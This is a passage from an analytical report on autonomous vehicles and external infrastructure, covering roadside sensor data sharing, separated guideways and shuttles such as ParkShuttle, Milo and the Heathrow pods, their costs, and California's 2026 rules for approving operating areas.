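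Researchers score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. In the figures below, a detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total space the two boxes cover. The second pair of rows comes from *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | What the roadside unit sends | Message size | Car alone | Car plus roadside |
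|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Object list | 336 bytes | 31.3 | 41.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | Raw laser points | 1.4 MB | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Raw laser points | About 1 MB | 59.3 | 68.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Compressed features | 128 KB | 59.3 | 76.2 |

The two studies used the same recordings, but their scores for the car alone differ by 28 points, so their scoring or training must have differed. Only comparisons within a study are safe. In Yang and colleagues' study, features scored higher than raw points with about an eighth of the data. The network for combining the views was probably better, since features can't contain more information than the points they came from. The study also reports 66.3 for object lists, but that figure looks unreliable because it is seven points above the overall score for the car alone, even though the scores at short, middle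 and long range are identical.

Roadside data also helps a car detect distant objects. For objects 50 to 100 metres away, Yu and colleagues' car scored 12.6 using only its own sensors, 18.8 when it also received lists of objects detected by roadside sensors, and 33.1 when it received the raw points from those sensors instead.

At ten messages a second, the object lists need about 0.03 megabits a second, the compressed features about 10 and the raw points about 111. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested standard vehicle radios in three cars and at one junction. The method that sent the least data took 298 milliseconds to send 60 KB from the junction, a rate of about 1.6 megabits a second. At that rate, a 128 KB message would take about two-thirds of a second.

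Slow radios can cancel the benefit of sharing sensor data. One method that combined data from three cars and the junction scored 75 on an unlimited network but 23 over the real radios, about the same as a car alone, which scored 18 to 24. The method that sent less data, using one car and the junction, scored 43 over the radios and 44 on an unlimited network.

The Waterloo team's 5G network was faster, but it still could not carry images reliably. Object lists of 1 to 2 KB took 24 milliseconds on average, and clusters of laser points, at 30 to 40 KB, took 44. Pairs of compressed images took 2.2 seconds, and 64% of them never arrived. Object lists are therefore the obvious choice for a live system, although they seem to work worst for pedestrians and cyclists, who most need protection. In the team's tests, merging the poles' finished lists scored 34 for these two groups, against 62 for merging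 the poles' laser points and images before detection.

### What happens in a tenth of a second

A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. If the receiving vehicle treats a message that old as current, it places the car 1.4 metres behind its true position. For a car 4.5 metres long, the reported and true bounding boxes then share only 53% of their combined area (3.1 ÷ 5.9), barely enough to count as a detection. The overlap falls to 23% after 200 milliseconds. After 300 milliseconds, the error is almost a car's length, and the software may register two cars.

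The usual remedy is to stamp each message with the time of the sensor reading and move the object forward:

estimated position = reported position + speed × age of the message

Combining sensor readings works only if the clocks agree. An error of 50 milliseconds between them shifts the measured position of a car travelling at 50 km/h by 0.7 metres. The sensors should also take their readings at the same moment. At Waterloo, a shared trigger kept most of them within 5 milliseconds of the intended moment, while untriggered sensors were up to 40 milliseconds off.

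The formula assumes that the object keeps its speed. If a car starts braking at 5 m/s² just after the reading, the estimate is wrong by half the braking rate times the square of the delay. The error is 2.5 centimetres after 100 milliseconds, 63 centimetres after 500 and 2.5 metres after a second. Prediction can compensate for a short delay, but not for a message that arrives a second late. Pedestrians are slower but can change direction at once.

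### Tests with late, misplaced and missing data

Yu and colleagues simulated delay by pairing each reading from the car with an older one from the junction. With object lists, the score fell from 41.9 to 40.2 at a delay of 100 milliseconds and to 35.3 at 200. Estimating each object's speed and moving its position forward to compensate raised these scores to 40.8 and 36.7, recovering only part of the loss. The loss is smaller than the overlap calculation might suggest, probably because many vehicles at a junction are slow or stationary.

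Later methods tolerate longer delays. *Flow-Based Feature Fusion for Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2023) introduced FFNet, which sends features together with a prediction of how they will change. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, FFNet beat raw-data fusion on DAIR-V2X while sending about a hundredth of the data. *DATA* (2025) reported a score of 75.6 at a delay of 500 milliseconds, compared with 72.2 for FFNet.

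Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) take a more cautious approach in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*. Their system keeps the last features it received, adjusts them for known changes in the sensor's position, and lets a neural network make only limited corrections. They tested it on DAIR-V2X under a stricter rule that requires 70% overlap.

| Condition | Score |
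|---|---|
| No delay | 66.4 |
| Irregular delay averaging 300 ms | 64.0 |
| Irregular delay averaging 500 ms | 63.5 |
| 500 ms delay, with blocks of data missing | 62.1 |
| 300 ms delay, with position errors of about 0.5 m and 0.5° | 58.9 |

The position errors lowered the score by about five points, a larger drop than half a second of delay caused. A vehicle that uses roadside data therefore still needs good localisation, because it has to place those measurements on its own map. The comparison covers only methods that combine data, so it doesn't show whether a car with bad position data would do better ignoring the roadside unit.

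Yang and colleagues designed their system to cope with lost messages. A neural network fills in the missing data using the data that did arrive and the car's own sensor data. With 90% of the data lost at random, the system scored 66.9, down from 76.2 but still above the 59.3 of a car using only its own sensors. However, it processed about six frames a second, slower than the ten produced by the lidars in the recordings.

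An unfamiliar junction caused more trouble than any of these faults. For *UrbanIng-V2X*, Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) recorded data from two cars and seven sensor poles at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. When they trained detectors at two junctions and tested them at the third, a car alone scored 18.3 and the best feature-sharing method scored 25.5. Sharing object lists scored 11.1, worse than the car alone. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of matching one list with another.

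They also tested one method at both familiar and unfamiliar junctions. It averaged 38.2 when the training data included other recordings from the same junctions, and 24.2 when it did not. This makes some of the other results look optimistic. Ning and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned individual moments from their recordings to training or testing, so the test probably included scenes almost identical to ones in the training data.

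### Is the driving any safer?

Average precision gives a parked car behind the vehicle as much weight as a moving one about to cross its path. Many of these tests also provide little evidence about pedestrian detection. FFNet's developers used labels for cars, buses, trucks and vans, Yazgan and colleagues tested only vehicle detection, and CooperScene's first release labels only cars. In Ingolstadt, where researchers did score pedestrian detection, the best method using roadside poles reached 4.6 out of 100 at the unfamiliar junction, up from 0.7 for a car alone but still too low to protect pedestrians.

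Better detection also may not make the driving safer. If a car already slows for a blind corner, an earlier warning about a cyclist might make the ride smoother without preventing a crash. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their count of laser points can't replace a test in which the vehicle acts on the data.

*Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the software drive in a simulator. It uses scenes in which a vehicle fails on its own, adds pedestrians and large vehicles to block the view, and ensures that a useful roadside unit is always available. This is a sensible way to test whether a system can use roadside data at all, but it can't show how many crashes the data would prevent on ordinary streets, where most junctions are less dangerous and some units will be broken.

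The closest thing to evidence from real driving is Baidu's claim, reported by Shift Magazine (2021), that connecting its robotaxis to roadside equipment cut interventions and disengagements by 62% and time stuck in congestion by 30%. Baidu also sells such equipment, and disengagements are a poor proxy for crashes. Interpreting the 62% would require knowing whether the same cars drove the same streets with the connection on and off.

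To test convincingly whether roadside data helps, a company could switch it on and off at random each day, keep the software and routes the same, and count hard braking, near misses and interventions. Crashes would be too rare to compare in a small zone.

### Beijing's equipped district

Beijing has built roadside sensing on a larger scale than any other city described here. The first phase of its demonstration zone in Yizhuang put equipment at 28 junctions along 12.1 kilometres of road, or about one every 430 metres (China Daily, 2021). Yu and colleagues, who recorded at 28 junctions in the zone, say that each had four pairs of lidars and cameras, or 112 pairs in total. Their dataset uses only one pair from each junction.

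The zone's office explained its reasons in slides published by ITU (2021), the United Nations telecommunications agency. The slides describe a pole with a radar, a camera and a computer. One stated aim is to help "low-cost vehicles" reach a high level of automation. This means the city would pay for some of the sensing equipment so that each car could carry less.

This saves money only if enough cars share the equipment. Baidu's robotaxis cost about $75,000 each in 2021, including about $25,000 for onboard sensors. Suppose roadside equipment costs $100,000 per junction and lets each car do without half its sensors, saving $12,500. The savings from eight cars would cover one junction, and those from 224 cars would cover all 28, not counting cleaning and repairs. The savings disappear if the cars also have to drive on streets without the equipment, because they then need their full set of sensors.

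By October 2024, equipment in Beijing's test zone covered 600 square kilometres, and officials planned to extend the zone to about 3,000, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Plans to Vastly Expand Autonomous Driving Test Area* (2024). *City drives forward development of autonomous vehicle technology* (Hao, 2025) still gave the area as 600 square kilometres in August 2025.

Other Chinese cities are following. The government has drafted a standard for grading roadside equipment in 20 pilot cities, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in January. It lists ten uses as ready for wide adoption, including traffic-signal information and automatic emergency collision avoidance. The equipment requirements are much lower for signal information, because a late message about a light may delay a car by a few seconds, while a late warning may cause a crash.

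### Apollo Air: driving with roadside sensing alone

In May 2021, Baidu and Tsinghua University announced Apollo Air, a system that Baidu said allowed Level 4 driving on open public roads with roadside sensors instead of the car's own lidar, radar and cameras. Ji Tao, a Baidu manager quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, described "sensorless vehicles" working with small roadside sensors, wireless links and data centres.

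Baidu had a good reason to test cars without sensors even if it never meant to sell them, because a car's own sensors can hide faults in the roadside system. If a car without sensors misses a cyclist, the fault must lie in the roadside equipment or its link to the car. Traffic Technology Today reported that Apollo Air was meant to expose such faults and to provide a backup for ordinary self-driving cars.

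A taxi service that relied only on roadside sensors would be fragile. The car would be blind wherever coverage had a gap, and a lorry parked beside a pole could create one. If the network failed, the car could not check the road even while it was stopping. Baidu's claim was about what the system could do, but a company also needs to know how often it fails.

### Hamburg and Ingolstadt

Besides its own cameras, radar and lidar, Hamburg's HEAT minibus used data from sensor masts along the route and a city map accurate to a few centimetres, according to *Project HEAT* by Hochbahn, the city's transport operator. The bus could also communicate with traffic lights, according to Innovation in Politics' *HEAT*. Staff in a control centre watched each trip.

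The masts were meant to extend the bus's view so it could go faster than other automated shuttles. ITS International reported that the 2019 plan was for 50 km/h on a 1.8-kilometre route. When passenger service began in October 2020, the bus ran at up to 25 km/h on a route of about one kilometre, according to Siemens' *HEAT* (2020), a little faster than the 12 mph cap at Charlotte. Assuming the same half-second delay and firm braking as earlier, a vehicle needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 km/h and 26 metres from 50 km/h, so the original plan required a clear view more than three times as long.

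Almost 1,400 people rode the HEAT bus in its last phase, from August to October 2021. Hamburg Business (2021) reported that later projects would have to show whether automated buses need roadside equipment in larger areas. HEAT alone could not settle this because its operators ran the bus on an equipped route and had no similar route without masts for comparison.

German researchers are still working on the question. The three junctions in Ingolstadt have 17 thermal cameras and 12 lidars, which is a lot of hardware to keep clean and aligned. A separate project on supporting automated shuttles with networked infrastructure ended in November 2025. The sensor company SONAH produced a final report, *Safe use of automated shuttle vehicles in urban traffic* (2026).

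### Should a car depend on the street?

Supporters of roadside sensors make a strong argument that a car can't detect what is hidden from its own sensors, however good its software, while a sensor on a pole across the junction can. Tony Peng of Baidu told Shift Magazine that gains from onboard sensors will eventually level off, and that eliminating road deaths will require roadside ones. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that connected vehicles could prevent up to 595,000 crashes a year in the United States, but this is a forecast and includes crashes prevented by messages between vehicles.

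Yu and colleagues say it is "widely agreed" that cars need roadside equipment to reach Level 5. This claim is odd because a car that needed the equipment would have a limited ODD, which would make it Level 4.

The argument against depending on roadside equipment is mostly about maintenance. The city or a contractor maintains it, but the robotaxi company is responsible for a crash. Outdoor sensors get dirty, and a knock can put them out of alignment. In freezing rain at Waterloo, ice blurred the cameras and blocked some of the laser beams, so the roadside data got worse when a car most needed it.

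Small failure rates also add up over a trip. If each junction's equipment works 99% of the time and a route passes 28 junctions, the chance that all 28 are working is 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. About one trip in four would meet at least one failure, which is too often for a service to stop each time, so the car has to be able to drive safely without the equipment.

A car that uses roadside data to pass a row of parked vans at 30 mph instead of 17 depends on that data for as long as it drives at 30, so it is hard to treat the data as a bonus, as many engineers would. The ODD has to specify both speeds, and the car has to slow down in time when the messages stop. The software also has to distinguish "nobody is behind the van" from "the sensor can't see behind the van". A plain object list looks the same in both cases, so each message should include the area the sensor currently covers.

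### Do robotaxis need it in 2026?

The leading American robotaxi services do not appear to use roadside sensors. Wu and colleagues, writing in June 2026, say that today's automated vehicles rely on their own sensors and operate as "solitary entities". Tesla would also have found it hard to expand so quickly to eight cities if junctions in each had needed equipment first, and Waymo's approved area in California covers far more road than anyone has fitted with lidars. The conclusion is still an inference from a general description and from where the companies operate. It applies only to roadside sensing, since robotaxis still use mobile networks for bookings and remote assistance.

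Baidu's robotaxis have used roadside data, but its figures imply that they could also drive without it. Interventions fell 62% after the cars were connected, so they were already driving before that, with more interruptions. Chinese companies may still need the equipment to get permission to operate. In Shenzhen, whether a whole district opens depends on its equipment, so a robotaxi company could have to wait for roadside poles even if its cars never use them.

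## What do separate lanes, guideways and altered streets remove?

Separating a vehicle from other traffic can remove most of the hard parts of driving, but only where the separation continues. Landmarks and guide cables help a vehicle find its position, reserved lanes and barriers keep most other traffic out of its way, and a full guideway keeps out almost everyone. Driverless vehicles were carrying passengers on a fenced track near Rotterdam in 1999, long before any robotaxi service. A plan to extend that service along about 300 metres of ordinary road has since failed.

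| Aid | Example | What it removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, magnets, guide cables | Milo, Eiheiji | Most of localisation | Detecting people and objects on the path and predicting what they will do |
| Reserved lane | I-94 in Michigan | Most lane changes and most vehicles cutting in | Drivers who enter it anyway, debris, joining and leaving |
| Crossings with barriers | ParkShuttle | Judging whether a crossing driver will give way | People who go round the barrier, faults in the barrier |
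| Full guideway | Heathrow, Masdar City | Other traffic and nearly all pedestrians | Spacing the vehicles, merges, stations, breakdowns |

### Rocks and birdhouses in Arlington

From August 2017 to August 2018, Arlington, Texas, ran an automated shuttle called Milo between its two big stadiums and their car parks on event days. Some of the car parks are more than half a mile from the gates, a long walk in the summer heat, and the city of about 400,000 people has no regular bus or rail network. According to the National Academies, an American research body that studied the pilot, Milo was the first low-speed automated shuttle in the United States to offer the public a regular service.

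Milo, a pilot in Arlington, Texas, used two first-generation EasyMile EZ10s, an earlier version of the shuttle that later ran in Fairfax. They ran only on a park path about 10 feet wide, which they shared with pedestrians and cyclists but not cars. The two event routes were half a mile and three-quarters of a mile long. The shuttles could reach 15 mph but averaged 8 mph. Because the path was on city land, Arlington needed neither state permission nor a federal exemption.

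Milo's path had no traffic lights or cars, but the shuttle had trouble working out where it was. Its laser scanners had to match the surroundings to a stored map, and the open water and grass around a small lake beside the path gave them far less to match than the kerbs and buildings of a city street. The shuttle also needed a precise position, because a shuttle two metres wide on a three-metre path has half a metre to spare on each side, and ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres.

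EasyMile's engineer surveyed the route in May 2017 and recommended changes. The city put rocks along the edge of the lake and birdhouses beside the path to give the lasers fixed reference points. It also added concrete turnouts, because two shuttles could not pass each other, and put up signs for the people sharing the path. Staff had to keep the grass and trees trimmed.

Grass cuttings left on the path after the trimming made the shuttle stop, because it treated them as obstacles. The shuttle lost its satellite position under one bridge, and the operator sometimes had to drive it by hand. It couldn't keep up its speed on a steep stretch, so EasyMile advised carrying no more than 10 passengers in a vehicle designed for 15. A group of baseball fans once shook the shuttle with passengers inside, and the attendant got out and calmed the fans down.

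The rocks and birdhouses helped the software only with localisation, not with telling a heap of cut grass from something solid or predicting what a cyclist would do. A person had to be on board throughout the year to deal with such cases.

Arlington judged the pilot a success, since its aims were to try the technology and show it to the public. Urbanism Next's *Milo Pilot Program Closeout Report*, a summary of the city's own findings, credits the pilot with a perfect safety record. In the rider survey, 99% said they enjoyed the trip and felt safe, but the city didn't survey the people who shared the path with the shuttles. Milo gave a little over 1,600 rides at more than 110 events, or about 15 per event. The lease on the two vehicles cost $265,213, or about $166 a ride, not counting any pay for attendants.

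### A cable under the path in Eiheiji

In the Japanese town of Eiheiji, small electric carts run on a path that was once a railway line. They steer by sensing the magnetic field of a current-carrying cable buried under the path, so they don't need satellite signals or added landmarks to locate themselves. In May 2023 the carts became Japan's first Level 4 passenger service, on about two kilometres of the path at no more than 12 km/h.

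That October, a cart touched an unattended bicycle at the side of the path. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for months. The investigation traced the collision to the camera software, which had been trained on too few images of bicycles seen from directly behind. The cart was on its correct line, but the cable that kept it there could not prevent a collision with an object sticking out into that line.

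### What a painted line can do

A self-driving vehicle has much less to predict in a reserved lane than in ordinary traffic, because it rarely has to change lanes and most nearby vehicles are moving the same way at a similar speed. In 2020, the road-technology company Cavnue and the state of Michigan announced such a lane for about 40 miles between Detroit and Ann Arbor, mainly along the I-94 motorway. By 2024 they had equipped a three-mile section with roadside sensors. Ordinary drivers could still use the lane during the pilot, so it tested the equipment more than the effects of separating traffic.

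Drivers can cross a painted line, and the difference in speed between a fast lane and a slow one makes that dangerous. Suppose an automated car is doing 65 mph in the reserved lane, past a queue moving at 10 mph, and a driver in the queue pulls out in front of it. With the half-second delay and firm braking used earlier, the automated car needs a gap of about 73 metres to slow to 10 mph without hitting the other car. If the gap is 50 metres, they collide. A human driver in the fast lane would have the same trouble, but the automated car still needs to detect other vehicles even though it has a reserved lane.

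The vehicle also has to get in and out of the separate lane. If the lane runs beside the central divider and the exits are on the other side, every trip ends with a move across all the ordinary lanes. The software must therefore be fully able to merge in motorway traffic, even if it does so for only a minute per trip.

### Barriers: the ParkShuttle

The ParkShuttle runs between Rotterdam's Kralingse Zoom metro station and the Rivium business park in Capelle aan den IJssel. The town wanted to reduce parking and attract companies to the new business park, and the distance was too short for a bus, tram or train. Tests began in 1997. The vehicle ran empty for three months, then carried test passengers and a steward for another three while the team simulated crossing traffic, and after that it ran without the steward.

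The service opened in February 1999 with three vehicles on 1,300 metres of track, carrying about 600 passengers a day, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. To save money, the builders laid a plain strip of asphalt three metres wide at ground level. Only a fence one metre high and some bushes separated the track from its surroundings, according to *Pilot project*, a description of that first version. Most automated transit systems of the time had completely closed tracks.

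Boersma, Mica and colleagues (2018), in *Driverless electric vehicles at Businesspark Rivium near Rotterdam (the Netherlands)*, describe the second version, which entered service in 2005. It had six vehicles, five stops and 1.8 kilometres of track, with a top speed of 32 km/h. Its designers dealt with each part of the driving separately:

- **Localisation.** There is a magnet in the asphalt every four metres. Between magnets, the vehicle measures distance by counting turns of its wheels. If that count is off by 2%, the error reaches only 8 centimetres before the next magnet corrects it. Over a whole trip without magnets it would reach 36 metres.
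- **Crossing traffic.** Barriers come down across the side roads. The software doesn't have to judge whether an approaching driver has noticed the shuttle.
- **Other shuttles.** A central computer divides the track into sections and lets a vehicle enter one only when it is free, much as railway signals do.
- **Obstacles.** Two laser scanners on the front look for anything on the track.

Obstacle detection gave the most trouble because it was the one task the track did not eliminate. The first vehicles stopped for pigeons and blowing newspapers. The supplier, 2getthere, added the second laser and adjusted the settings until the shuttles ignored birds and newspapers, assuming that birds would fly away. The shuttles still stop for people, including the skaters and cyclists who have sometimes used the smooth asphalt. When that happens, the shuttle sounds its horn, and a control-room operator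 talks to the person over an intercom or walks out to the track.

The only collision Boersma and colleagues record came from the section system. In December 2005 a shuttle lost contact with the central computer and stopped, as designed, at the end of its section, blocking a single-lane overpass. The operator released the section by hand so that another vehicle could enter it, but did so twice, and two empty shuttles drove onto the overpass from opposite ends. The road was more sharply humped than the specification allowed, so neither shuttle's lasers detected the other in time. At top speed, each shuttle would have needed about 12 metres to stop, so two approaching each other need a clear view of about 25 metres.

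Service did not resume until September 2008. The companies improved the software and radio coverage and retrained the operators. Boersma and colleagues report no further accidents up to 2018. By then the shuttle was carrying 1,200 passengers a day, who waited at most two and a half minutes at busy times. Six new vehicles began carrying passengers on December 5, 2022, according to Pitane Blue, a transport news site.

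Published ridership totals for the ParkShuttle differ by a factor of nine. In October 2026, *Van experiment tot vast onderdeel in dagelijks woon-werkverkeer* (Barel, 2026) reported its millionth passenger. A week later, Drimble's *Al 27 jaar vervoert deze wagen zonder chauffeur passagiers* (2026) put the total at nine million. The smaller number may cover only the new vehicles, since a million passengers from December 2022 to October 2026 is about 1,000 per weekday, close to the earlier rate. Nine million looks a little high, because reaching it at 1,200 passengers per weekday would take 29 years without a break, and the service was closed for several of its 27 years.

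### Crossings without barriers

Low-speed shuttles in the United States usually had to cross roads without barriers, so their planners changed the route or the signals. The National Academies' *LSAV Mini Case Studies* describes several of these shuttles. In 2019, Denver's transit agency ran an EasyMile shuttle on a one-mile loop at 10 to 12 mph and drew the route to avoid a busy road with a 45 mph limit. At Bishop Ranch, an office park in San Ramon, California, planners identified left turns across oncoming traffic as a hazard, and they proposed changing the timing of the traffic lights so the shuttle could cross a major road.

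Retiming a signal gives a slow vehicle enough time to clear the junction. It doesn't stop another driver from running the red light, which a barrier mostly does, and each second added for the shuttle shortens the green light for other traffic. That may be acceptable for a few crossings an hour, but a taxi service with hundreds of cars could not expect it at every junction.

### Guideways at Heathrow and Masdar

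At Heathrow Airport in London, small driverless pods have linked Terminal 5 with a business car park since May 2011. Each carries four people and their luggage at up to 25 mph on a mostly elevated guideway, according to Arup's *Heathrow Personal Rapid Transit PRT, London*. Isles (2014), who worked for the manufacturer, counted 21 pods, three stations and 3.8 kilometres of one-way guideway. The guideway passes over seven roads and two rivers, so the pods never meet the traffic.

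By 2014 the pods had carried 1.2 million passengers and covered 2.5 million kilometres without a driver, three years before Waymo began driverless operation in Arizona. The distance is strong evidence that the machinery is reliable, but it can't be compared with a robotaxi's mileage because the pods didn't have to predict cyclists or read traffic lights.

The planning that remains on a guideway is mostly scheduling. Where two tracks join, the control system has to leave a gap for each pod. It controls every vehicle on the line, so it can reserve that gap before the pod sets off. Stations are harder to schedule, because people are slow to board and leave bags in doorways. A breakdown is also worse than on a road. In Mountain View, California, planners considered a guideway or reserved lanes with a 20-passenger vehicle every 30 seconds. If one vehicle stopped for ten minutes, 20 more, carrying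 up to 400 people, would arrive behind it. The planners also had to think about how to get passengers off an elevated track.

The pods are still running, though they have aged. Atack (2025), in *So who holds the Heathrow Parking Pods contract?*, complained about the state of the interiors and gave the fare as £8. Figures from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA (2026), still list pod parking among Heathrow's sources of revenue. But the network never grew. *Heathrow Airport's Personal Rapid Transit System Proves to be a Viable Transport* (2014) mentions plans to extend it to Terminals 2 and 3, but the airport later dropped those plans.

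The planners of Masdar City in Abu Dhabi first intended to ban cars and move people around the city in pods running beneath the streets, leaving the level above to pedestrians. The first pods opened in November 2010 on about 1.5 kilometres of track with two passenger stations, and could reach 40 km/h. The pods worked, but the developers had decided a month before the opening not to extend the system, because raising a whole city by one storey cost too much.

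### Tunnels with drivers

The Las Vegas tunnels have most of the advantages of a guideway, yet they opened with human drivers. The Boring Company, Elon Musk's tunnelling firm, opened the first 1.7 miles under the city's convention centre in 2021. The tunnels have no pedestrians between stations, no crossings and no weather. Passengers ride in ordinary Tesla cars, which the company says have carried as many as 32,000 people in a day. In 2025 the company was testing Tesla's driving software in the tunnels, still with a person at the wheel.

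The technology for driverless operation on a separated route had existed since at least 1999. The vehicles probably explain the difference. Heathrow's pods and the ParkShuttle were designed together with their tracks, whereas the Boring Company put road cars in a tunnel and planned to add software meant for streets. The stations are also busy, with cars pulling in and out as people walk to them, and some later routes use surface roads. Separation makes driverless operation much easier, but someone still has to build and approve a system that uses it.

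### The last 300 metres at Rivium

The ParkShuttle was supposed to show how a separated service could move into ordinary traffic. Boersma and colleagues describe a plan for the third generation to start on the old track in 2019 and continue in 2020 along about 300 metres of public road to a river ferry stop. They wrote that it would be the first automated vehicle to use a public road without a steward. 2getthere's *RIVIUM 3.0* later gave the date as 2021 and expected the extension to raise ridership by 20%, to about 3,000 a day. That implies 2,500 a day before the extension, about twice the figure Boersma and colleagues give.

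The ParkShuttle has not moved onto the public road. In July 2026 a proposal to the town council, Gemeente Capelle aan den IJssel's *Omgevingsplanwijziging Rivium, MER en monitoring MER, actualisatie parkeernormen 2025 en Beeldkwaliteitsplan Rivium* (2026), stated that the shuttle would not run there, for technical reasons. The proposal is a planning document about the whole district, so "technical reasons" could mean anything from the sensors to the approval process.

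The 300 metres would have been about a seventh of the longer route. On the rest, the shuttle relies mostly on magnets, barriers and the section system, none of which exists on a public road. There it would have to find its own position, judge whether drivers will give way and get past a badly parked van, so it would need nearly everything a robotaxi needs. The experience gained on the track since 1999 helps with batteries, doors, passengers and control-room procedures, but very little with those tasks.

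If the shuttle needs a steward for the last 300 metres, the company running it must either pay someone to ride the whole way or have one waiting where the track ends. Three operators already look after the ParkShuttle in shifts, and wages are its largest running cost even without drivers. Adding a steward to each of six vehicles would remove much of the reason for automating the service.

The same pattern appears at other sites. Four-way junctions in Fairfax and the car park at the Wright Brothers memorial were among the hardest parts of the routes. Paths cross and people get on and off at these places, so a separate lane cannot remove them and still take passengers where they need to go.

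### Should pedestrians adapt?

In 2018 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that the public should partly adapt its behaviour to self-driving cars. He sat on the board of Drive.ai, a Californian start-up that was about to carry passengers in Texas. When someone raised the problem of a person crossing the road on a pogo stick, Ng replied that developers should work with governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", rather than build AI to handle every such case. On this view, safety depends on the street and the people in it as well as on the software.

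Nobody expects a train to swerve, so railways have fences and level crossings, and children learn to stay off the tracks. For its part, Drive.ai painted its vans bright orange so that people would notice them, fitted screens that showed pedestrians what the van was about to do, and used fixed pick-up points.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that companies had promised their cars would end road deaths, but now seemed to promise this only if everybody else changed their behaviour. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Ng of moving the goalposts. Their objection is strongest for people who can't adapt, such as a small child who won't learn the rules, or Aramitsu Kitazono, the judo competitor hit in the Paralympic village, who could not see the shuttle. A railway also occupies only a thin strip of a city, and if every street needed the same caution,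 people on foot would lose a great deal so that others could ride.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. It is reasonable to ask people not to jump in front of vans, and every driver relies on them not to. But a developer who counts on this in a safety case has to show how often people will comply. The ParkShuttle's designers asked people to stay off the track and put up a fence, but they also fitted lasers to detect anyone who got onto it.

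Drive.ai's own record is too short to settle the argument. After a pilot in a business park in Frisco, it began an on-street service in Arlington in October 2018, a few months after Milo ended. According to City of Arlington's *Arlington Concludes Successful Pilot Program with Drive.ai*, the vans ran on weekdays between offices, restaurants and the stadium district. They made 765 trips, or about five per weekday. City of Arlington's *Autonomous Vehicles* gives the total distance as a little over 440 miles, so the average trip was less than 0.6 miles. The service closed on May 31, 2019. The National Academies attribute the closure to Apple's purchase of the company, so it is little evidence of how well the vans drove or how considerate Arlington's pedestrians were.

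Experience with later services counts against the idea that pedestrians had to change. Arlington's third pilot, RAPID, provided more than 113,000 trips before it ended, according to the City of Arlington's *RAPID On-Demand AV Pilot Ends After Success in Arlington*. That is about 70 times Milo's total and nearly 150 times Drive.ai's. Waymo now carries passengers in San Francisco, where pedestrians have not been retrained.

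### What a mile of separation costs

According to the professional network Women in Transport (2020), Heathrow's system cost £30 million for 2.4 miles, which is £12.5 million per mile. Isles describes the guideway as one-way, so a mile of route with a track in each direction would cost about £25 million. These figures appear to include the 21 pods.

A ground-level lane is much cheaper. Computable reports that the Rotterdam region set aside €4.13 million to lengthen the original ParkShuttle track and add a second lane. Extending 1.3 kilometres of single track to 1.8 kilometres of double track adds about 2.3 kilometres of lane, or about €2.9 million per mile of lane. The true figure is somewhat higher because the overpass and tunnel kept a single lane.

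The Baidu robotaxi of 2021 cost about $75,000 and needs no track. At the exchange rates of the time, one mile of Heathrow's one-way guideway cost as much as about 260 of these cars, and one mile of ParkShuttle lane cost as much as nearly 40. Special vehicles are expensive too. Computable's *85 miljoen voor zelfrijdende shuttle op openbare weg* (2017), whose title omits the decimal comma in 8,5, puts the investment in the third-generation ParkShuttle at €8.5 million. That is about €1.4 million for each of the six shuttles, though some of the money was for other parts of the project.

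This comparison understates the robotaxi's cost, because $75,000 covers only the car. Robotaxi companies have also spent billions of dollars on software and testing, and they pay for maps, depots and remote staff. But a company can spread the cost of software over every city it enters, while each new mile of guideway costs about as much as the last. Heathrow's owners could not have chosen robotaxis in 2011, because nobody could sell them a car that drove itself on airport roads.

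Where enough people make the same short trip, a guideway can still pay for itself. Heathrow's pods carried roughly 360,000 passengers a year up to 2014. At that rate over 30 years, the £30 million cost would come to about £2.80 per ride, before interest, repairs and staff, compared with a fare of £8. With a tenth of the passengers, it would be £28 per ride. A planner therefore has to predict decades of demand for one line, whereas a robotaxi company that misjudges demand can move its cars to another street.

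## How is the boundary approved, and what happens when a vehicle reaches it?

In California, a company proposes its own ODD and the state approves it. The software must then keep the car within those limits, which is easy when the limit is a line on a map and much harder when it is rain or flooding. A car that reaches a limit can stop, and one stopped car is usually only a nuisance. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer more than 1,500 times, and a few held up firefighters and an ambulance.

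### California's rules of April 2026

Under rules California adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety operator, then without one, before it applies to deploy a commercial service. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to enlarge an approved ODD needs 25,000 miles. Makers of low-speed vehicles need only 10,000.

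These distances are short compared with Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for reported crashes, which is 1.6 million miles. The 20 cars of the imaginary two-square-mile pilot would cover 50,000 miles in 17 days. The minimum is also the same for an ODD of any size. The company has to spread its miles throughout the ODD, so in 50,000 miles its cars would pass each point about 1,250 times on 40 miles of street, but only five times on 10,000 miles of street. A company that asks for a bigger area can therefore submit less evidence about each street.

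Most of the argument has to come from the safety case, which must cover functional safety (what happens when a part fails), safety of the intended function (harm when nothing has failed, for example when working software misreads a scene), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The California DMV may ask outside experts to help review the case. For remote staff, its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* calls for response times and for the average and longest delays on the data link.

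A company has to apply again before it adds an area, a road type, a vehicle model or new hours, or drops a restriction. It has to apply again for a higher speed only if the increase is more than 15 mph. A company could therefore go from 25 to 40 mph without a new application, although the stopping distance on a dry road would rise from 18 to 41 metres.

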